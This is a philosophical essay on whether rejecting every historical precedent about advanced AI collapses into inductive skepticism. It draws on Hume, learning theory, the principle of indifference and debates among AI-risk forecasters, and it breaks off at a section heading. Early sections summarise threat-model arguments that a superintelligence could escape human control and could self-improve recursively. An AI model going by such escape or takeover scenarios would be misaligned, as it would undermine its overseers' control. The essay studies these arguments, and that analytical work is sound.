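# Whether rejecting all precedents about AI collapses into inductive skepticism

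## What it means to reject every precedent about AI

People who forecast the effects of advanced artificial intelligence, systems well beyond those now in use, often argue from precedents. A precedent is a past case or class of cases offered as evidence about advanced AI, such as the spread of electricity or the record of mistaken alarms about new machines. Other forecasters reject such comparisons, arguing that nothing like advanced AI has existed before. Rejecting every precedent, rather than criticizing a particular one, raises a philosophical difficulty because predictions normally draw on past observations. If no past case bears on advanced AI, it is unclear how anyone could predict anything about it, or why the same reasoning would not rule out prediction in general. Ruling out all prediction in this way would be a form of inductive skepticism, the view that no inference from observed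 cases to unobserved ones is justified.

Disputes about AI precedents usually begin with a historical record. Miron argues in *Will AI Destroy the World?* that catastrophic forecasts about new technologies overestimate the harm and underestimate how well people adapt. In the 1960s, for example, people feared that automation would cause mass unemployment, but new industries emerged instead. Miron allows that this time might be different, "but we would bet against it". Fortune (2026) reported a similar discussion in May 2026. Jamie Dimon, who runs the bank JPMorgan Chase, cited agriculture, electricity and the internet as evidence that economies replace the jobs they lose. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, warned that AI is moving faster than all of these. A difference in speed is a difference of degree, so the older technologies are still comparable with AI. A stronger reply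 is that AI differs in kind, so the record does not apply to it at all.

### The reply that AI is different

*But AI is Different* (AgentMa, 2026) sets out this stronger reply to attack it. The post, which appeared on the Effective Altruism Forum at the end of May, gives three examples. In each, someone makes an empirical or historical argument that people overstate the risk from AI, and someone else answers that AI is different.

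One argument from precedent is that humans can control AIs because they have controlled coerced populations for millennia. Those who reject the precedent reply that enslaved people could revolt but had broadly human goals and limited power, whereas a superintelligence, a system far more capable than any human, would be both stronger and more alien. A second argument concerns optimization, the strict pursuit of a single objective. Humans and chimpanzees are not strict optimizers, and strict optimization may not even be coherent for a mind that has sparse data and must generate its own hypotheses, so there is little reason to expect it of AI. The reply is that enough intelligence will find proxies to optimize and workarounds that nobody can foresee. The third argument concerns recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, which then do the same. Writing in May 2026,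 AgentMa saw none. No firm was firing its programmers to buy computing power, and in AgentMa's view the binding limits were the build-out of computing power and progress in algorithms, which itself depends on computing power. The reply is that a system one step above humans would get around limits that humans think are binding. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* argues in much the same way. It predicts that a self-improvement loop will begin within two to ten years and make other people's calculations about what AI cannot do moot.

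AgentMa finds that, whatever the comparison, the defender imagines a future system powerful enough to break it. Three moves then make the claim irrefutable. In what AgentMa calls "reference-class escape", the defender declares that the subject is superintelligence, which lies outside any sample. In "capability-as-universal-solvent", the defender assumes that enough intelligence removes every bottleneck. In "disanalogy on demand", the defender relies on the vagueness of the imagined system, which nobody has specified closely enough to rule out whatever difference the argument needs. As a result, neither history nor the behavior of present systems ever counts as evidence against the claim.

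AgentMa blames this immunity for the gap between well-informed people who put the risk at 0.01 and those who put it at 0.5. The gap is real, but its cause is less certain. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2024) describes a forecasting tournament held in late 2022 whose participants spent months trying to persuade one another. The median AI expert still put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, and the median specialist forecaster put it at 0.38%. A follow-up study traced many of the disagreements to differences of worldview that go beyond AI, which fits poorly with the idea that one premise about AI explains the whole gap.

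AgentMa's other complaint is about track record. Scholars with full archives still disagree about what ended slavery and how much the internet added to economic output, so AgentMa argues that armchair predictions about an unprecedented system should be worse. An AI agent posting as Luci replied, in a comment on the Substack copy of *But AI is Different*, that if the future is that hard to predict, comparing AI to coerced populations or past panics is as doubtful as rejecting every comparison. AgentMa accuses the defender of holding an untestable belief of a type that has predicted badly. The charge that rejecting every precedent collapses into inductive skepticism is more serious, since it would leave the defender with no predictions at all.

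### Induction, reference classes and analogy

An inductive inference runs from observed cases to unobserved ones, and its conclusion could be false even if its premises are true. Henderson's *The Problem of Induction* uses an example from David Hume. All the bread of a certain appearance that people have eaten so far has nourished them, so the next loaf that looks like it will too. But the next loaf could poison them. An inductive skeptic holds that the earlier loaves give no justification for expecting anything of the next one, and Hume supplied the classic argument for this conclusion. The skeptic can still go on eating bread. Hume never disputed that people make such inferences, but he asked what the inferences rest on.

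Forecasters can estimate the chance of an outcome in a new case from how often it occurred in a reference class, a set of past cases. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of a car insurer, which can estimate a driver's risk of an accident from how often drivers in the same city have had accidents, and can narrow the class by age or type of car.

Forecasters take the outside view when they predict from the record of similar cases, and the inside view when they predict from the workings of the case itself. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman, who named the two with Amos Tversky, noticed the difference in the 1970s while leading a team that was writing a school curriculum in Israel. In *Beware the ‘inside view’*, Kahneman recalls that the members privately guessed how much longer the work would take, and the guesses clustered around two years. Kahneman then asked the team's curriculum expert how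 similar teams had fared. About 40% had never finished, and the rest had taken seven to ten years; Kahneman's team took eight. Kahneman calls the close match a fluke and says the case for the outside view has to rest on more general grounds, including a proper choice of reference class. That choice matters a great deal for AI. Freitas-Groff (2023) combined and interpreted reference classes in different ways and got starting estimates for human extinction from AI by 2070 that ranged from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6.

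Many precedents are single cases with no frequency attached, and these work as analogies. The known case is called the source, and the case the conclusion is about is called the target. *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (Bartha 2013) sets out the form of the argument. The source resembles the target in certain known respects and has some further feature, so the target plausibly has that feature or a similar one. In 1785 Thomas Reid argued that because the other planets, like the Earth, orbit the sun and turn on an axis, and several have moons, it was "not unreasonable" to think that they might have inhabitants. A disanalogy is a difference between source and target that is said to weaken the inference, such as the thin air on Mars. In AgentMa's example of control, the source is coerced human populations and the target is AI systems. The inferred feature is that the powerful keep control,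 and the disanalogy is that a superintelligence would have more power and stranger goals.

### Three strengths of rejection

People who say that AI is different may be rejecting very different amounts of evidence. Selective rejection discards a particular precedent. For example, one popular argument uses human evolution to predict that AI systems will acquire goals their makers never intended. Evolution selected apes for spreading their genes, yet the humans who resulted do not make that their aim. Following the researcher Quintin Pope, Barnett (2024) objects in *Against most, but not all, AI risk analogies* that ancestral and modern humans are more like the products of two separate training runs than like one trained system in new surroundings. Even if this objection is correct, it does not rule out any other precedent. Vivek S, replying to AgentMa, rejects a precedent only for some questions,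 arguing that the history of earlier technologies is a good guide to how AI will spread through the economy but a poor guide to whether AI will automate all human cognitive labor, because AI has a much clearer mechanism for doing that than electricity or television had.

Cross-domain rejection discards all comparisons between AI and other things, but keeps the study of AI itself as evidence. It would discard many comparisons. The Institute for Law & AI's *AI is Like…* surveys 55 analogies and does not claim to be exhaustive. Barnett comes near this position in urging that "we should largely stop relying on analogies", and predicts the future by extending the trends of 2024, when developers were already training language models to be helpful to people. But Barnett makes an exception for someone who looks for all the relevant cases instead of picking one for its emotional effect, and asks why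 a speaker who compares AI to a hand-raised chimpanzee did not choose a golden retriever. The computer scientist Boaz Barak, in *Metaphors for AI, and why I don't like them* (2023), calls AI based on deep learning "a fundamentally new concept". Barak distrusts both articles that call AI nothing new because it is just like X and articles that predict Y because AI is just like X. But Barak accepts that some aspect of AI may be like X, which falls short of full cross-domain rejection.

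To reject every precedent about AI is to deny that advanced AI resembles anything anyone has observed, including present AI. *Current AIs Provide Nearly No Data Relevant to AGI Alignment* (Ruthenis, 2023) may come closest to this position. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means a system that can model the world and act on it as flexibly as a human. Ruthenis argues that findings about large language models, the systems behind chatbots, do not necessarily apply to AGI, much as studying gorilla neurology would be little help in winning a philosophical debate against humans. But Ruthenis still uses humans as a precedent, placing them and some human collectives in the same reference class as AGI, and infers the danger of AGI from the way humans plot, deceive, and fight viciously over small differences in values.

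So none of these writers rejects every precedent. The position still matters, because a person can reach it one step at a time. Someone who answers a historian, then a biologist, and then an engineer who has tested today's models by saying that AI is different may end up rejecting every precedent without ever stating that as a principle.

### The charge of collapse

The charge against the total rejecter consists of five numbered statements, the third of which follows from the two before it.

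1. Every empirical prediction assumes that the case it concerns resembles, in some relevant respect, something that people have observed.
2. The rejecter denies that advanced AI has any such resemblance to anything observed.
3. So no prediction about advanced AI has support, whether it is a prediction of disaster or of safety.
4. The rejecter's ground is novelty, and every future case is novel, so the same ground takes away the support for every prediction about anything.
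5. The claim that AI is different itself rests on experience.

Premise 1 is related to Hume's uniformity principle, the assumption that unobserved cases resemble observed ones. The premise covers both the inside view and the outside view. Kahneman's team guessed two years without thinking of other teams, even though its curriculum expert knew of several. But it was still extrapolating from the two chapters it had already written. David Manheim similarly argues against Barnett that extending current trends without a detailed model of how AI works is "reasoning by analogy with extra steps".

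Premises 1 and 2 together imply local collapse, the result that no empirical prediction about advanced AI has support. Someone who rejects every reassuring precedent on these grounds therefore has no support for a forecast of catastrophe or a forecast of safety. Narayanan and Kapoor, who doubt the forecasts of catastrophe, come close to local collapse for one quantity, the probability that AI will cause human extinction. They consider animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents with mass deaths, but find no reference class for it and no theory from which to deduce it. They conclude that the published figures are guesses. But they do not accept premise 2, because they call the lack of a reference class "a matter of degree, not kind" and grant that past breakthroughs and catastrophes offer qualitative lessons.

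Adding premise 4 leads to global collapse, in which no empirical prediction about anything has support. Even tomorrow's loaf of bread is a new loaf. People also find novelty easily in routine work. In *The Uniqueness Trap*, Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues asked the managers of 219 IT projects to rate, from one to ten, how far they agreed that their project was unique and therefore hard to compare with others. Fifty-nine answered seven or higher, but the researchers found that in all 59 cases the same organization or industry had already carried out a similar project. One manager gave a ten to the installation of a standard warehouse package that the company had already installed in nearly 1,000 other places, because this was the first installation in the Czech Republic.

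Premise 4 depends on the reason someone gives for rejecting precedents, regardless of how many they reject. Someone who rejects a single precedent merely because AI is new relies on a reason as broad as that of someone who rejects them all, whereas Barnett rejects the evolution precedent for a specific reason that doesn't reach as far.

The remaining result, which follows from premise 5, is that the position undermines itself by relying on the kind of grounds it rejects. The claim that advanced AI will be unlike everything before it is about something nobody has yet observed. If that claim rests on experience, and experience supports nothing about advanced AI, then the claim has no support either. Barak's reasons for calling AI new do rest on experience. They include test results for two versions of the language model GPT-3, one with 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the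 model) and one with 175 billion. The larger version was only slightly better at predicting the next piece of text, giving the right one a probability of roughly 17.7% against 14%, but its accuracy at subtracting three-digit numbers was 94.2% against 9.2%. From this Barak infers that more can be different, which is an induction from observed models.

AgentMa would not grant premise 5 for everyone. According to AgentMa, people who say that AI is different usually infer this from a concept of intelligence and what sufficient intelligence must be able to do, not from any observed instance. Someone who rejects every precedent on those grounds avoids the charge of self-undermining, because they are not relying on the kind of evidence that total rejection excludes. But they then have to explain how anyone can learn from a concept what future machines will do.

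## What is left when no resemblance is assumed

Premise 1 of the charge was that every empirical prediction assumes some resemblance between the case it concerns and something people have observed. Anyone who hopes to predict future machines' behavior from the concept of intelligence alone has to deny this. In *Of the inference from the impression to the idea*, a section of the *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739), Hume argued that no object considered by itself implies the existence of any other. His shorter version of the argument, in the *Enquiry* (1748), uses the example of one billiard ball rolling toward another. A hundred different events might conceivably follow. Both balls might stop dead, or the first might come straight back or leap off sideways. Reasoning without experience gives no ground for preferring any of these outcomes. People expect the second ball to move because they have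 seen other balls collide.

### Hume's dilemma

People remember many cases of flame, all accompanied by heat, so they expect heat when they next see a flame. Hume calls this regular pairing in experience constant conjunction, and he asked what leads people to infer from the remembered cases to the new one. If this inference comes from reason, it must rely on the uniformity principle, that unobserved cases resemble observed ones. Hume therefore looked for an argument that would support the principle, and allowed for only two kinds. A demonstrative argument works from the relations between ideas, as in geometry, and its conclusion can't be denied without contradiction. A probable argument concerns matters of fact and draws on experience.

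No demonstrative argument can show that the future will resemble the past, because people can conceive without contradiction that the course of nature changes. Nobody expects trees to flourish in December and decay in June, or something that looks exactly like snow to fall from the clouds and taste of salt or burn like fire, but abstract reasoning can't rule out either.

Nature's past uniformity doesn't prove that nature will stay uniform unless some further argument connects the two. Inferring future uniformity from past uniformity is a probable argument. It moves from observed cases to unobserved ones, so it already assumes the principle it is meant to support. Hume describes this as going in a circle.

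Hume also considers whether hidden powers offer a way around the dilemma. Perhaps bread has nourished people because it has a power to nourish, and whatever has that power will nourish them again. Hume grants the power for the sake of argument and asks why anyone expects to find it in the next loaf. People recognize bread by its color and texture, not by its power to nourish. Past experience shows at most that certain loaves had the power when people ate them. If someone replies that, in our experience, things that look alike have had like powers, Hume asks why that experience should extend to new cases, and any further appeal to experience raises the same question.

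Hume concluded that habit, not reasoning, leads people to expect the future to be like the past. A child who has burned a hand on a candle avoids the next candle without going through any argument.

### Needing the assumption and justifying it

It is easy to confuse the claim that inductive inferences need the uniformity principle with the claim that they are unjustified because nobody can support that principle. In Henderson's numbered reconstruction of the argument, the need for uniformity is the second premise, and the conclusion that induction is unjustified is the last line. Reaching that conclusion requires several more premises, including that an inference is unjustified unless a chain of reasoning leads from its premises to its conclusion.

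Many replies to Hume attack those later steps. Some philosophers hold that a rule of inference can justify beliefs if it is reliable, even if nobody can show that it is. Others, following Wittgenstein, hold that a few principles are so basic that they don't need an argument. Don Garrett and David Owen go further and deny that Hume meant to reach the verdict. On their reading, he was describing how the mind works, and showed only that people don't arrive at their expectations by reasoning.

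None of these replies defeats the charge of collapse, because the charge depends only on the claim about need. Even if Hume's skeptical conclusion is wrong and people are entitled to assume uniformity, a person who rejects every precedent about AI has given up that assumption for AI, so the entitlement doesn't support their predictions about it. Hume, by contrast, wrote in the *Enquiry*, "As an agent, I am quite satisfied in the point", and kept making the assumption while admitting that there was no argument for it.

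Someone who rejects all precedents about AI loses the support of experience even without showing that AI will be unlike everything before it. Hume overstates the point when he says that "all experience becomes useless" if there is any suspicion that the past may be no rule for the future. A slight suspicion should only weaken an inference. But someone who altogether suspends the assumption that the future will resemble the past is no better placed to predict than someone who thinks it false.

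### The same result by counting

Hume's argument depends on an eighteenth-century account of ideas and causes, which someone who rejects all precedents about AI might not accept. The "No Free Lunch" theorems are a counterpart from learning theory, the mathematical study of how programs learn from examples, and they don't depend on that account. They state that no learning method beats chance across all possible problems. To do better on some problems, a learner needs an inductive bias, meaning whatever leads it to prefer some hypotheses over others that fit the data equally well. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) proves a version of the theorems by simple counting.

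Suppose a function assigns one of k possible outputs to each of n inputs, and a learner has seen the outputs for m of the inputs. Their Proposition 1 states that exactly kⁿ⁻ᵐ functions agree with what the learner has seen, and that at any unseen input, each of the k outputs occurs in exactly kⁿ⁻ᵐ⁻¹ of those functions. This is because the observations do not restrict the outputs for the remaining n−m inputs, so each of those outputs can be any of the k values. Fixing one of them leaves n−m−1 free.

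In their example there are 19 inputs and 19 possible outputs, both numbered from 0 to 18. The learner sees that 4 goes to 4, 8 goes to 8 and 11 goes to 11, and has to say where 0 goes. Most people would say 0. But 19¹⁶ functions (about 288 quintillion) fit the three observations, and they divide evenly among the 19 possible outputs for 0, with 19¹⁵ (about 15 quintillion) for each.

One rival to the obvious rule, f(x) = x, is f(x) = x + (x−4)(x−8)(x−11), where the output is the remainder after division by 19. The added product is zero at 4, 8 and 11, so the rival fits the observations, but it sends 0 to 9. It looks contrived. A learning theorist might explain this by noting that the obvious rule belongs to a small family, the 361 straight lines, while the rival belongs to the 130,321 cubic curves, which can fit almost any three points by luck. Ebtekar and colleagues reply that the rival also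 belongs to a family of only 361, the cubics that begin with x³ − 4x². Fitting to either small family works well if it contains the true rule and badly otherwise. The observations don't favor the straight lines, so the preference for them has to come from the learner.

A learner can try to avoid any preference by starting with a uniform prior, which gives each of the 19¹⁹ functions the same probability. Each observation then eliminates the functions that disagree with it and leaves the rest equally probable. After three observations, the chance that 0 goes to 0 is 1/19. If the learner then sees the outputs for all eighteen inputs other than 0, and each output matches its input, 19 functions remain, one for each possible output for 0, so the chance is still 1/19. The learner retains every output it has observed, but its predictions for the remaining inputs never improve.

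A learner can't acquire a preference for straight lines and other simple rules from experience alone, even if such rules have worked before, because choosing a preference on the basis of earlier problems is itself a learning problem. Ebtekar and colleagues show in Corollary 2 that the same count applies to it. They give every possible function a number and treat the series of problems as one large function, from the position of a problem in the series to the number of its solution. Even if a thousand earlier problems all had the solution f(x) = x, the possible continuations of the series are split evenly among all 19¹⁹ solutions to the next one. Natural selection can't supply the preference from nothing either. If creatures with randomly chosen functions survive only by giving the right answer each day, those that survive three days do no better than chance on the fourth, unless the original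 population already favored some functions over others.

Corollary 2 matters for AI because forecasters often defend a method by its record. Someone might trust the outside view because it has been more accurate than the inside view in planning projects, or distrust predictions of catastrophe because earlier ones failed. Both arguments depend on forecasts about AI resembling earlier forecasts. A person who rejects every precedent therefore can't appeal to a method's track record or to the history of electricity.

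These results don't show that learning is impossible, and Ebtekar and colleagues don't think it is. They argue for a bias toward hypotheses that a short program can express given the information the learner already has, an idea they take partly from Gerhard Schurz's case for preferring methods accessible to us. Henderson describes a more modest response by Tom Sterkenburg and Peter Grünwald, who point out that learning theory still guarantees good results relative to a chosen model. So the counting argument, like Hume's, shows that learners need an assumption but leaves open whether any assumption is reasonable.

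It also calls for a small correction to premise 1. An inductive bias need not be a belief that the new case resembles old ones. A person could start out convinced that advanced AI will be dangerous, and that prediction would assume no resemblance to anything, but no observation could support it. Premise 1 should therefore say that every empirical prediction *with support from experience* assumes some resemblance. Local collapse still follows, because it concerns only support. A total rejecter is left with a prior, a set of probabilities that nobody has tested against anything.

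### Indifference

Someone who rejects all precedents about AI but doesn't want their prior to be mere prejudice may turn to the principle of indifference, which assigns equal probabilities to hypotheses when there is no reason to favor one over another. These probabilities depend on how one divides up the possibilities, so the principle is a less neutral way to reason about an unprecedented technology than it seems.

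| Outcomes treated as equally probable | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| Catastrophe; no catastrophe | 1/2 |
| Extinction; disempowerment; neither | 2/3 |
| Catastrophe; stagnation; slow growth; rapid growth | 1/4 |

Disempowerment here means that people survive but lose control of their future. This counts as a catastrophe, so two of the three outcomes in the second division are bad. A list with b bad outcomes and g good ones gives a probability of catastrophe of b/(b+g). A forecaster can bring this as close to 1 as they like by splitting the bad outcomes more finely, or as close to 0 by splitting the good ones, without learning anything about AI.

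Indifference can give conflicting probabilities even for precise quantities, not just for vague words like "catastrophe". In *The Principle of Indifference and Inductive Skepticism*, Smithson repeats Bas van Fraassen's example of a factory that makes cubes with sides of up to one foot. Indifference over side length gives a probability of 1/2 that a cube's side is under half a foot. The same cubes have faces with an area under a quarter of a square foot, and indifference over area gives them a probability of 1/4.

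Smithson's main example concerns induction. A newly discovered process produces either A or B each time it runs, and nobody knows anything else about it. One way to be indifferent is to treat every sequence of results as equally probable. A run of i As then has probability (1/2)ⁱ, and a run one longer has half that, so the chance of another A is still 1/2 after any number of As. This is the uniform prior from the last example, and it rules out learning from past results. Another way is to treat every proportion of As as equally probable. Among i results there can be from zero to i As, so each of the i+1 possible proportions has probability 1/(i+1). The chance of another A after i As in a row is then (i+1)/(i+2), which is 99% after 98 As.

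The two priors already disagree over two trials. Indifference over proportions gives 1/3 each to AA and BB but only 1/6 each to AB and BA, because the two mixed sequences share the 1/3 assigned to an even split. It therefore favors sequences in which the second result matches the first. This lets someone who uses the prior learn from experience, but it also assumes resemblance before the first observation, so a person who rejects every precedent is not entitled to use it.

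Michael Huemer has tried to find a correct division in advance by applying indifference at the most basic explanatory level, so that causes come before effects. For example, suppose that someone draws a red, blue or green marble from a bag and turns on a lamp only if the marble is red. The color determines whether the lamp is on, so Huemer treats the three colors as equally probable. The lamp then has a 1/3 chance of being on, rather than the 1/2 that would follow from treating "on" and "off" as equally probable. For the unknown process, he takes the objective chance of producing A as basic and treats all values of that chance as equally probable, which yields the formula in which past results change the prediction. Applied to AI, the proposal would rule out counting outcomes like those in the table and would start from whatever produces them.

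Huemer's calculation improves on counting outcomes, but it doesn't help the rejecter much, because it assumes that the chance stays the same over time. Huemer shows that even a small initial probability of a stable chance is enough, since a long run of As will raise it. Smithson responds by adding a hypothesis on which the chance is stable until now and then drops to zero. This hypothesis fits the run of As as well as permanent stability does, so the run can't favor either. If the two start out equally probable, the probability of another A tends toward 1/2 as the run grows. Preferring permanent stability requires assuming at the outset that the future will be like the past. A rejecter faces the same choice over a machine that has behaved well in every test, because good behavior so far fits both lasting safety and safety that ends tomorrow.

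So someone who rejects all precedents and falls back on indifference gets an answer that depends on how they divided the possibilities. A commenter on AI as Normal Technology, the newsletter of Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, argued for example that because most arrangements of atoms are not humans, maximal uncertainty over those arrangements makes the chance of doom very high. But the same reasoning would make doom just as likely by tomorrow morning, with or without AI. People dismiss that conclusion because they know from experience that arrangements of atoms tend to persist.

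### Agnosticism and the safe uncertainty fallacy

The economist Tyler Cowen drew the opposite conclusion from uncertainty in the Marginal Revolution post *Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn in human history* (2023), advising readers to "take the plunge" with AI. Cowen argued that no one can foresee AI's long-run effects, just as no one at the start of printing or of fossil fuels had much idea of the changes they would bring. Cowen therefore recommended "radical agnosticism" about predictions of existential risk (human extinction or a comparable disaster), treating every specific scenario as unlikely. Cowen also distrusted pessimistic arguments in particular, because it is easier to describe how things might be destroyed than how they might hold together, so people who reason about the future from a blank slate grow gloomier the longer they talk.

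Scott Alexander replied in *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, on Astral Codex Ten. The fallacy is to argue that a situation will be fine because it is completely uncertain. Alexander imagines astronomers spotting a hundred-mile-long alien starship on its way to Earth. People would have no idea what was going to happen, but they wouldn't take that as a reason not to worry.

Alexander couldn't find a version of Cowen's argument that worked. Starting from a very low estimate because few things ever threaten to kill everyone depends on the choice of reference class, and Alexander shows how easily one can find another. None of the hundred or so major inventions since the beginning of agriculture has caused human extinction, which suggests a risk near 0%. But a more intelligent human species has succeeded an older one about a dozen times, and by Alexander's account it wiped out its predecessor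 each time, which suggests a risk near 100%. Giving extinction a 1% chance because it is one of a hundred possible outcomes also fails. If that reasoning worked, imagining more outcomes, such as the aliens handing out gingerbread cookies because their religion requires it, would make the alien starship less dangerous.

The point about counting scenarios seems to me decisive if Cowen meant what Alexander takes him to mean.

 

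Each detailed scenario may well be unlikely, but many different scenarios can end in extinction. If a hundred mutually exclusive scenarios have a 1% chance each and thirty of them end in extinction, the chance of extinction is 30%.

However, Alexander's own rule for ignorance has the same defect. Alexander says to assign 50% to a statement about which we are totally uncertain, such as "bloxors are greeblic". We are just as uncertain whether bloxors are both greeblic and heavy, or greeblic and not heavy, so each of these should get 50% too. But together they cover every way of being greeblic, so the probability that bloxors are greeblic would be 100%. The figure of 50% comes from dividing the possibilities in two, just as 1% comes from dividing them into a hundred. Alexander's 33% estimate of the risk from AI doesn't rest on this rule. Alexander presents it as the result of long thought, and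 says that anyone who departs from 50% needs to make a specific case.

Cowen also relies on more than uncertainty. He claims on Marginal Revolution that the long calm in American life is ending anyway, so standing still isn't an option, that AI will bring immense benefits, and that a delay might hand the lead to China. These claims make his case for going ahead more than a bare fallacy. But they are predictions, and some rely on precedent, because Cowen counts printing and fire as technologies worth having despite their harms. Someone agnostic about everything to do with AI could not expect the good to outweigh the bad, as Cowen does.

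In *The economy could survive a downtick in A.I*, Yglesias (2026) reported in September that Cowen had been challenging people who worry about AI to make predictions that investors could use. Yglesias answered that the advice he had received from such people was mostly optimistic about the market, and that some of it, such as buying shares in the chipmaker Nvidia, had paid off well. That record is better evidence about their grasp of the industry than about extinction, which no investor could profit from predicting.

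### Whether unreliable probabilities favor inaction

Narayanan and Kapoor draw a more careful conclusion from uncertainty. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, they find neither a reference class nor a theory for extinction from AI, and they contrast this risk with the risk from asteroids. No one has observed an impact large enough to end civilization, but scientists have observed thousands of small ones and can extrapolate from them to the frequency of large ones. They can also use data from nuclear tests to estimate how large an impact must be to darken the skies and ruin agriculture. An unprecedented event can therefore have a well-supported probability, though in this case the estimate depends on accepting that large impacts are related to small ones in a regular way. Narayanan and Kapoor find no comparable relation for AI.

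A forecaster's good record may not be enough to make a guess trustworthy. A record of calling elections correctly, for example, wouldn't make anyone believe the same forecaster's unexplained announcement that aliens will land within a year. A forecaster can also have an excellent record while greatly exaggerating tiny risks. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who both know the true probability of every event, but one of them never gives a figure below 1%. Showing that this forecaster is worse would take on the order of a hundred million predictions under one standard scoring method, and about a trillion under another.

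The same problem affects decisions. Suppose a safety measure costs one unit and would prevent a loss of ten if a catastrophe is coming. It is worth buying if the probability of catastrophe is above 10%. A forecaster who gets 50% from one list of outcomes will buy it, and one who gets 5% from a longer list won't, even though they have the same evidence.

Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that governments should adopt policies that help even if the risk is negligible and reject those that make sense only if it is urgent, especially restrictions on AI development, which they say are likely to increase the risk. In a comment on the newsletter AI Snake Oil, since renamed, Aryeh L. Englander argued that if nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can say with confidence that restrictions are unnecessary or harmful. Englander also asked whether policies that ought to help even if the risk is negligible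 should also help if it is high.

The objection succeeds against the claim that restrictions would increase the risk, because that is a prediction about AI and needs evidence like any other. It is weaker against the rest of the position, because Narayanan and Kapoor also rely on a political principle. They hold that a state should not limit people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject, so those who want restrictions must justify them. For the same reason, they examine why forecasters might overestimate the risk but not why they might underestimate it. A principle about the burden of proof can guide a government that knows nothing about the odds, but it doesn't reduce the risk, and people may prefer a different principle. Another reader of AI as Normal Technology remarked that if a spaceship full of aliens landed, people would expect their governments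 to keep the aliens away from the population until someone understood them better.

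## Whether induction rests on one uniformity or many

A person who rejects every precedent about AI loses support for every prediction about AI, but may still expect the next eclipse to arrive on time. Premise 4 of the charge threatens that expectation too, because if AI's newness is the reason for rejecting precedents, every future event is also new. Someone could also argue for global collapse from what the person has given up. If all predictions rely on a single assumption that nature is uniform, nobody can drop that assumption for AI and keep using it for eclipses. Hume seems to have had a single assumption in mind when he wrote that any suspicion that the course of nature may change would make all experience useless.

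### Sober's diagnosis

The philosopher of biology Elliott Sober argued in 1988 that Hume had confused two claims. As Henderson explains the objection, Hume was entitled to say that each inductive inference has some presupposition, but he said instead that they all have the same one. Let P(i, a) mean that the inductive inference i presupposes the empirical assumption a. The two claims are then:

- ∀i ∃a P(i, a): for every inference, there is an assumption that it presupposes.
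- ∃a ∀i P(i, a): there is an assumption that every inference presupposes.

Even if every inference rests on some assumption, it doesn't follow that all inferences rest on the same one. To conclude that they do is a quantifier-shift fallacy, which swaps the order of the quantifiers "every" and "some." Similarly, every apartment in a building can have a key that opens its door without the building having a master key. All inferences may share an assumption, but someone would have to identify it.

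Hume rested all induction on the uniformity principle, which is hard to state in a way that is both true and useful. It is false if it means that every observed pattern will continue. Henderson gives the example of a person who has been under 40 on every birthday so far, which is no reason to expect to be under 40 on the next. Perhaps all inductive inferences share the weaker assumption that some patterns continue, but a person can accept that and still think that AI will break every pattern. Any version in between has to specify which patterns continue, and soon becomes a list of separate assumptions.

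Sober replaces the principle with ordinary scientific knowledge. In a passage that John Norton quotes in *The Large-Scale Structure of Inductive Inference*, Sober points out that people who expect the sun to rise tomorrow can cite a well-confirmed theory of planetary motion. If challenged on the theory, they can support it with other observations and theories.

An example from Sober's *Let's razor Ockham's razor* shows that whether an observation supports a hypothesis depends on the background theory. Suppose that species A and B have wings, while species C and the common ancestor of all three have none. If A and B are the closest relatives, wings need to have evolved only once, but whether the wings are evidence for this relationship depends on how often species gain and lose them. If the chance of a change is 10% along every branch of the family tree, the pattern has a probability of 8.1%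 if A and B are the closest relatives and 0.9% if B and C are. If the chance of a change is 50%, the probability is 12.5% either way, so the wings are not evidence for either relationship. Under some unequal rates, they even count against A and B being the closest relatives.

Biologists often defend the simpler family tree by appealing to a general preference for simple hypotheses. Sober replies that simplicity is a good guide in a given field only because of facts about that field, and that these facts may differ completely from one field to another. Aristotle similarly argued that the qualities that make someone a good general may have nothing in common with those that make someone a good flute player.

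Predictions about AI and predictions about eclipses also rely on different assumptions. Someone who infers from the history of steam engines that AI won't cause lasting unemployment assumes something about how economies absorb machines, while an astronomer who predicts an eclipse assumes a theory of how the Earth and the Moon move. A person can deny the assumption about economies without casting doubt on the theory about the Moon.

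### Induction without a fixed rule

In *What did Hume Really Show about Induction?*, Okasha (2001) went further than Sober and denied that people follow any general rule when they learn from experience. Okasha argued that Hume's skeptical argument succeeds only if people do follow such a rule. Any such rule works only if the world has a certain kind of order, and Okasha thinks that an empiricist should assume this order only provisionally. Someone who followed a rule unconditionally would have to keep following it even after finding that it didn't work.

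People change how they reason as their background beliefs change. For example, Kelly (2010), in *Hume, Norton, and Induction Without Rules*, trusts *The Wall Street Journal* more than the *National Enquirer* because of what he knows about newspapers and tabloids. He would distribute his trust differently if he knew different things about them.

Okasha took up Sober's diagnosis in *Does Hume's Argument Against Induction Rest on a Quantifier-Shift Fallacy?* (2005). Many philosophers admit that Hume described inductive reasoning badly but think his skeptical argument is as strong as ever. Okasha finds these views hard to reconcile, because Hume was claiming more than that inductive inferences can go wrong. If each inference has its own assumption, a person who tries to justify it goes back from one assumption to another, possibly forever, instead of arguing in a circle. Okasha suggests this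 may be an improvement: "Perhaps infinite regresses are less bad than vicious circles after all."

Okasha's model of learning without rules is Bayesian. A Bayesian starts with a probability for each hypothesis and, on learning something new, updates it to the probability they had already assigned to the hypothesis conditional on that information. Henderson objects that this way of updating is itself a rule, and that all Bayesian learners share it. The objection is fair, but someone can follow this rule and reject precedents about AI without also rejecting them about eclipses. Suppose someone gives a catastrophe from AI a probability of 1/2 and thinks that no past observation should change this, while every eclipse that arrives on time makes them more confident of the next. Their probabilities are consistent, and they apply the same rule to both subjects. They reach different results because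 of their starting probabilities, which determine what is evidence for what.

Consistency is a low standard, and this person's 1/2 has no more support than any other number. Okasha grants in *Bayesianism and the Traditional Problem of Induction* (2005) that Bayesianism doesn't solve Hume's problem. One reason, according to de Canson's *Bayesianism and the Inferential Solution to Hume's Problem* (2025), is that nobody can justify the Bayesian rule independently of the starting probabilities.

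### Lange's reply

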